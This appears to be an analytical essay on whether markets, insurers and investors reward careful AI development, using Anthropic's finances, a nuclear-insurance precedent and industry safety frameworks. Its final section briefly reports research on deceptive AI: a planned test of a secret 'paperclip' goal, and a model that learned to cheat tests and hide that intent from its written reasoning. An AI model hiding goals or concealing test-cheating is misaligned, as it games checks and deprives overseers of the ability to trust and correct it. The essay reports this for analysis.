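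Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are much more sceptical. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), they find that insurers often do little to reduce risk. Trout cites several failures from their work, including insurers that charged too little to win customers, didn't coordinate with each other, or encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information. Competition makes some of these failures hard to avoid. If one insurer spends $1m finding out which precautions work, its rivals can copy its safety rules without paying for the research.

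The history of cyber insurance supports the sceptics. CSIS says that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never found a way to verify customers' precautions well enough to discipline them. AI insurers may do better because they can test a model directly, but they have to retest it each time it changes.

Like lawsuits, pressure from insurers could discourage companies from looking for problems. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that insurers could in some circumstances use a company's internal report of a safety issue under the September accord to deny cover to its directors. The risk of losing cover might frighten directors into fixing the problem, but it might also make employees reluctant to put it in writing.

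Trout thinks both sides can be right, depending on the risk. Customers already punish developers for frequent product errors, so insurers can do little more to reduce them. Insurers could do more to prevent catastrophes that mainly hurt third parties, especially if overconfident founders underestimate the danger.

Insurers could pay for safety research that benefits several developers. Suppose a project costs $50m and reduces expected losses by $20m at each of four developers. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all four would save $80m. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly argues that a fire-resistant house protects its neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all of that protection.

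Trout therefore favours a single specialist insurer for the leading developers, preferably a mutual owned by its customers. The law would require these developers to insure against catastrophes and stop them from meeting the requirement through captives (insurers they own themselves) alone. Trout considers a broad requirement to insure against ordinary errors less useful. Trout works for AIUC, which could gain from compulsory AI insurance, though the company didn't fund the research.

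Even compulsory insurance wouldn't enable a large developer to pay for every disaster. Trout estimates that no company's combined property and liability cover exceeds $20bn, which is much less than the assets of the largest AI companies. These companies' existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the catastrophes people fear most from AI.

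### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry faced a similar shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Private insurers would cover only about $60m per reactor, far less than a severe accident might cost, and companies were reluctant to build plants without more protection. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators of large reactors to buy the available cover, added $500m of government protection and capped the industry's liability at the sum of the two.

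Congress later replaced most of the government's share with payments from the industry. Large reactors now have two layers of cover:

1. Each site carries about $500m of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator pays up to about $166m per reactor, wherever the accident happened.

With about 95 reactors, this provides roughly $16bn. Congress would decide what to do about any further damage. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to about $71m in claims and legal costs, which insurance covered easily. But Japan's government has estimated the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at well over $100bn, including the work at the plant.

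The second layer gives each operator a reason to care about its rivals' safety. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up a body to inspect and rate plants. A mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants has taken those ratings into account when setting premiums, so the owner of a poorly run plant can pay more even before an accident.

AI developers could form a similar pool, though there are far fewer of them. If six companies had to provide the same second layer, each would owe about $2.6bn after a rival's accident. That would give them a strong reason to inspect each other's work, but equal payments would make careful companies subsidise careless ones. To avoid this, the pool would need to set each company's share according to its risk, which would be hard to estimate because AI lacks the decades of operating data that the nuclear industry has.

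The liability cap is a harder problem. A $16bn fund would cover about 0.3% of the damage from a $5tn AI disaster, and a cap at that level would leave developers no financial reason to prevent the rest. Congress could require insurance without granting a cap, but then developers would have less reason to support the law than nuclear companies had in 1957.

Trout suggests that the government could charge developers premiums for the risk of disasters too large for private insurers. A developer with a 0.1% yearly chance of causing $5tn of harm would face a fair premium of $5bn a year, and would save $2.5bn of that by halving the risk. The premium would work like a tax on risk and could reward precautions that customers cannot see. But it would depend on someone's estimate of the chance of disaster, and an estimate of 0.001% would reduce the same developer's premium to $50m.

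## Is the reward large enough to keep a careful developer at the frontier?

Insurers and courts have so far done little to reward care, so sales have to cover most of its cost. Anthropic's accounts suggest that a modest price premium could pay for a lot of safety work. But it would cover only a small part of the cost of staying at the frontier.

### What care would have to earn

Anthropic's revenue was $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investment-research profile. The company spent $18.8bn on computing and infrastructure, which left 43% of revenue. The margin on an extra sale differs somewhat, because some of the computing trained new models and cloud companies take a fee. PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter, and an unsigned *Private Company Research Note* cites a leaked figure of 40%. A margin of 40% is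 therefore a reasonable assumption.

The cost of care is much harder to find. Sacra's detailed summary of the accounts gives no figure for safety or for research as a whole. The unsigned note cites a leaked figure of $4.1bn for training in 2025, about 56% of the $7.3bn Anthropic spent on computing that year. If the share stayed the same in 2026, research used about $10.6bn of computing in the first nine months. The true share may be lower because customers now use far more computing, but the estimate also leaves out researchers' pay.

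The table applies the break-even condition to these figures.

| Care as a share of research spending | Cost over nine months | Price rise needed | Extra sales needed | Price rise if care also loses 3% of sales | Extra sales if care also loses 3% of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.1bn | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| 5% | $0.5bn | 1.6% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 7.0% |
| 20% | $2.1bn | 6.4% | 15.9% | 7.6% | 18.9% |

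Anthropic's growth has made care much more affordable. In 2025, its revenue was only slightly larger than its training bill, so it would have had to raise prices by about 18% to cover extra spending on care equal to 20% of that bill.

Lost sales can matter more than the safety budget. If being careful costs a developer 1% of its research spending and 3% of its sales, the lost sales account for about four-fifths of the price rise it needs to compensate. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue over nine months, or roughly $1.7bn to $2.3bn. If Anthropic removed them all, it would have to sell about 6% more to its other customers to replace that revenue.

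Some of that enforcement would be good business anyway. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* describes Anthropic's efforts to limit distillation, in which other developers use a model's answers to train their own. Anthropic loses revenue when it blocks these customers, but also stops them from building cheaper competitors.

Safeguards on a released model can be cheap to run. In the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, Askayo (2026) repeats Anthropic's claim that a newer system of safeguards adds only about 1% to computing costs and rarely refuses harmless requests. Testers attacked the system for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats it on almost any subject. If the 44% of computing not used for research went to serving customers, the safeguards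 would have cost about $80m over the nine months, or 0.25% of revenue.

The cost of care also depends on whether a developer has spare computers. In the third quarter, demand exceeded Anthropic's capacity, and the company bought $5bn of expensive short-term computing, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. During a shortage, refusing a request costs little because it frees a computer for another customer, but safety tests become more expensive because they use the same scarce machines. Anthropic earned $1.72 for every dollar of computing that quarter, so $100m of computing spent on tests could have brought in at least $172m in sales. In a slump, tests could run on idle machines at almost no extra cost, but each lost sale would cost Anthropic nearly its full price.

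### What Anthropic has promised to spend on computing

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ by hundreds of billions of dollars because they count different things:

- **$265.6bn** covers fixed or minimum-guaranteed commitments up to June 2030, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*.
- **About $450bn** covers cloud agreements lasting seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic can't cancel. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* takes this from a draft that the Wall Street Journal saw, and gives over $600bn for all computing commitments.
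- **Roughly $500bn** is the total in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, which concentrates on the largest suppliers in the October prospectus and concedes that the sum depends on how one counts.
- **Roughly $800bn** is Zvi Mowshowitz's own estimate of all the computing commitments in that prospectus.
- **$895.4bn** comes from Anthropic's amended prospectus of November. It includes purchases and leases that run as late as 2045, even if the lease hasn't started. About half falls due before 2031.

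Even the largest total leaves out plans to spend $125bn to $150bn on Google's chips and more than $20bn with the chipmaker AMD, because those deals have no fixed dollar amount.

A safety premium is best judged against the payments due soon. Anthropic owes about $70bn for computing in the 12 months from the end of September, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. Sacra estimates that the company's annual revenue run rate had reached $80bn by the end of October. If customers paid 2% more because they thought Claude was safer, that would bring in $1.6bn a year, or about 2% of the computing bill. If sales fell 10% short of that run rate, Anthropic would lose $8bn, five times what the premium would bring in.

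A premium can therefore determine whether care pays for itself, but staying at the frontier depends far more on growth and investors. Anthropic had about $132bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the November share sale and private placements raised a total of $107bn. Most of that went to Anthropic, though the founders sold some of the shares. The company's funds comfortably cover the next year but not the next ten years.

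Investors could reward care directly by paying more for shares. If they had paid 1% extra for Anthropic's caution in the public offering, the company would have gained about $0.8bn, enough to fund more than nine months of care at 5% of research spending. But growth seems to have affected the price much more. Anthropic's valuation fell in October, although the company was no less careful at the end of the month than at the start. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, prospective buyers valued it at up to $2tn early that month, then at $1.4tn to $1.5tn after a briefing on its finances.

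### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's recent history suggests that a developer can stay at the frontier for years without breaking even. According to leaked audited accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07bn and costs of $34bn in 2025, resulting in an operating loss of $20.92bn. Nearly half of its costs were payments to Microsoft.

Anthropic spent about $1.04 for every dollar it earned in the first nine months of 2026. If each company had spent an extra 1% of its total costs on care, OpenAI would have needed prices 2.6% higher in 2025 to cover the cost, and Anthropic about 1% higher in 2026. These figures are for different years, and Anthropic was also losing heavily in 2025.

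Investors who tolerate losses can fund safety research before it earns anything, but they can also fund a careless rival's discounts. The Paypers, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $50bn and would reach $70bn by the end of the year. OpenAI also said it had cut the prices of its cheaper models and might cut them again. A careful developer that charges a premium has to compete with those prices, whether or not they cover OpenAI's costs.

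### Falling prices and cheaper rivals

Kharazian reports that the average price of a million tokens in Ramp's data fell by 21% in October. A 5% premium on tokens that cost $1 earns 5 cents. After a 21% fall in price, the same premium on the same tokens earns about 4 cents, so the developer has to sell 27% more tokens to raise the same amount for safety. So far, token use has grown faster than prices have fallen. The average also falls when customers choose cheaper models, so it overstates how much any one model's price has dropped.

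According to Sacra, Anthropic estimates that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600m between the second and third quarters. That is 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. In the table above, a developer that spent 5% of its research budget on care and lost 3% of its sales needed to raise prices by 2.8%. Price competition can therefore reduce revenue in one quarter by more than the premium would need to add.

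New kinds of work could put more pressure on prices. Between June and October, customer service rose from 0.8% to 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Kharazian expects customer service teams to prefer fast, cheap models. They still have reason to pay for accurate answers, as the Air Canada case shows, but a percentage premium on a cheap model earns the developer little money.

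Cheaper open models are also becoming available with the features business customers liked in expensive ones. Sacra notes that American hosting companies offer Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, on US computers with zero data retention. A company that mainly wanted privacy can now get it for less. But anybody who downloads an open model can try to remove its refusal rules, so this competition doesn't give third parties comparable protection.

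Anthropic has some power over prices. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic is strict about discounts once customers have used up the tokens they bought, and that this has given the more flexible OpenAI an opening. Customers may accept these terms because they trust Claude, or because it writes better code.

Even loyal customers can leave for reasons unrelated to safety. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

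Whether a safeguard pays for itself depends on how long rivals take to copy it. Suppose a developer with $80bn of yearly revenue spends $300m on a new safeguard, and customers pay 0.5% more for it. The developer earns an extra $33m a month and recovers its money in nine months. If rivals offer the same safeguard after six months and the premium disappears, the developer loses $100m.

### The race to the top

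Anthropic has long argued that a careful developer should partly aim to be copied. It hopes for a "race to the top", in which such a developer shows that a safeguard is practical and popular, and rivals adopt it to avoid looking worse. The developer loses its premium, but the whole industry becomes safer. If a safeguard prevents half of all incidents of some kind wherever it is used, and its inventor has 30% of the market, it prevents 15% of the industry's total. Once every rival copies it, it prevents 50%.

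Copying also stops rivals from undercutting the careful developer, much as a bank's entry requirement does. But the developer has to invent something new to earn another premium.

Safety frameworks are probably the best example of a careful developer's practice spreading to its competitors. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. OpenAI published its own framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. More recently, Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators, and OpenAI matched the promise within days. Microsoft's 2023 offer to defend customers against copyright claims also spread, although it protected buyers more than anyone else.

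In the dispute over data retention, by contrast, Anthropic changed its 30-day rule after OpenAI used the rule to compete for customers. The compromise may turn out to be a better safeguard, but rivals had no commercial reason to copy the original rule because their customers disliked it.

Developers can also weaken their safety frameworks in response to one another. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The public can therefore rely on those requirements only as long as no rival releases such a system. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the wider industry may not adopt similar safety measures, according to NDTV Profit.

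Customer demand explains some of this pattern. Developers quickly copy a feature that wins contracts, such as legal protection for customers. They also copied each other's safety frameworks and use of evaluators, but more because of regulators, staff and public opinion than because customers threatened to leave. Those pressures might support a race to the top even if careful developers earned no premium, but they can fade when politics changes.

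### Does the money buy care?

A careful developer may also respond to competition by becoming less careful. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

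If 56% of Anthropic's computing commitments for the coming year are for research, a one-month pause would idle about $3.3bn of computing. Anthropic would have to charge about 4% more to recover that within a year. It could reduce the loss by using the machines to serve customers instead. But if a rival released a better model during the pause, Anthropic could easily lose more in sales than the idle computing was worth.

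One reasonable argument for dropping the pledge is that if the most careful developer stops and the others continue, less careful companies will build the most advanced models. But the same argument applies to almost any costly precaution, so it gives a developer an excuse whenever care becomes expensive. The argument also undermines the claim that the market pays for caution, because a company that earned enough from its pledge would have had a commercial reason to keep it.

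Customers didn't visibly punish the change. The share of businesses on Ramp that paid Anthropic had its largest gain of the year in March. But the dispute with the Pentagon came to a head the same week as the change and probably attracted far more attention, so the figures can't show how customers would have reacted to the broken pledge alone.

Anthropic still supports a slowdown that includes its rivals. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, notes that the company confidentially filed its first draft prospectus on 1 June and three days later argued for keeping "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Mowshowitz concludes from the October prospectus that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but won't slow down alone. A joint pause would leave each developer with idle computers, but none would lose customers to the others.

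Anthropic may need to speed up. Mowshowitz says the prospectus makes AI that builds its own successors the core of the business plan, and claims that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude already wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) quotes a warning that this could make models advance "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures.

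More revenue won't close that gap if the company divides it as before. Suppose a developer spends 5% of its research budget on safety. Of every $100 that new revenue adds to that budget, $95 goes to making the next model more capable and $5 to making it safer. The developer does more safety research, but it also has a more powerful model to control. The reward leads to extra care only if the developer raises the safety share or gets more out of each dollar it spends on safety research.

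Some of the money also goes to competitors. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, about $3.1bn a month for computing once all the capacity is ready in December. A customer who chooses Claude over Grok because Claude seems safer therefore still helps fund SpaceXAI.

### Who decides how much to spend on safety?

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its shareholders can't force it to put profit first. It also has to weigh its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". But this duty sets no minimum for safety spending. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it, not people harmed by a carelessly developed model.

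Voting rights protect the founders more than the legal duty does. According to Anthropic, a company owned by the seven founders holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Los Angeles Times reports that this arrangement lasts until about three years after fewer than three founders remain. Public shareholders could therefore all object to a delay and still lose the vote.

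Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which generally chooses most of the directors. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than for AI safety. If the founders wanted to release a model that the trustees thought dangerous, the trustees might not be able to stop them.

This structure lets the founders accept lower profits for the sake of safety but doesn't require them to. They own about 10% of the company, a stake worth roughly $150bn at the offering price, so they would lose a great deal if the share price fell. Anthropic has shown that it will give up money for reasons other than sales. In the third quarter it would have made an operating profit if not for a charge of about $2bn for matching employees' donations to charity, though these donations don't make its models safer.

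Creditors and suppliers are harder to overrule than shareholders. Anthropic must pay Amazon and Google whether or not it uses the computers, and a default would threaten the company however its founders voted. PitchBook calculated that May's $965bn valuation already required yearly revenue of $345bn to $450bn by 2030, more than four times October's run rate. The founders can disappoint investors who expect that growth, but they have also signed computing contracts sized for rapid growth.

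### The gap between the product and the lineage

Customers reward the qualities they experience in a released model, while Anthropic's wider aim is to make the whole lineage of models safe. Much of the work toward that aim also improves what customers experience, but some of it only makes the lineage safer.

| Safety work | What buyers notice | Commercial reason to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting hidden instructions | Fewer hijacked agents | Strong |
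| Reducing invented facts | More reliable answers | Strong |
| Preventing theft of the model | Little, unless thieves also reach customer data | Strong, because a thief could sell or copy the product |
| Checking AI-written code used to build the next model | Fewer faults in later products | Strong for ordinary bugs, weak for flaws that customers never meet |
| Blocking help with weapons | Occasional refusals of harmless requests | Mostly the fear of scandal, lawsuits or new laws |
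| Testing whether a model in training hides its aims | Nothing, unless the behaviour reaches the product | Weak |

Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes early work on hidden goals. In 2023, an Anthropic team planned to give a version of Claude an open goal, such as answering helpfully, and a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. They wanted to know whether ordinary training with human feedback would remove the secret goal. A positive result would help every later model, but no customer would have paid for the version used in the test.

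FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is even further from a saleable product. It is a research prototype for proving that an answer came from a particular model without revealing how the model works, which could one day help developers check each other's promises. Sacra reports that Anthropic has no plans to use it itself.

Checks on an unreleased model pay for themselves when they prevent a sufficiently expensive, visible failure. Suppose a model supplies 40% of a developer's $80bn yearly revenue, and the developer has to withdraw it for three weeks after discovering a dangerous ability. At a 40% margin, the developer loses about $740m in profit. A $100m testing programme would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of such a withdrawal by about 14 percentage points. If most customers switched to the developer's older models in the meantime, as they could when Fable 5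 disappeared, the loss would be smaller and the programme would have to reduce the chance of a withdrawal by much more.

The commercial case for careful development is weakest for hidden flaws that pass from one model to the next. Suppose each new model has a 5% chance of picking up such a flaw and passing it to its successors. After ten generations, or about three years at Anthropic's pace, the chance that the lineage has a flaw of this kind is 40%. Better checks that halved each model's risk would reduce this to 22%. Until the flaw caused harm, customers would see the same product either way and would have no reason to pay for the checks.

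Some flaws trouble both customers and developers. A model that learns to cheat on tests during training, for example, may write code that passes a customer's tests without working properly. Coding customers notice this, so the developer has a good commercial reason to fix it. But demand can also favour a fix that only hides the problem. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model not to reveal an intention to cheat in its written reasoning, and with enough of this training it kept cheating but hid the intention. Customers who see fewer signs of cheating may be satisfied whether it has stopped or is only hidden, even though hidden cheating makes the next model harder to check.
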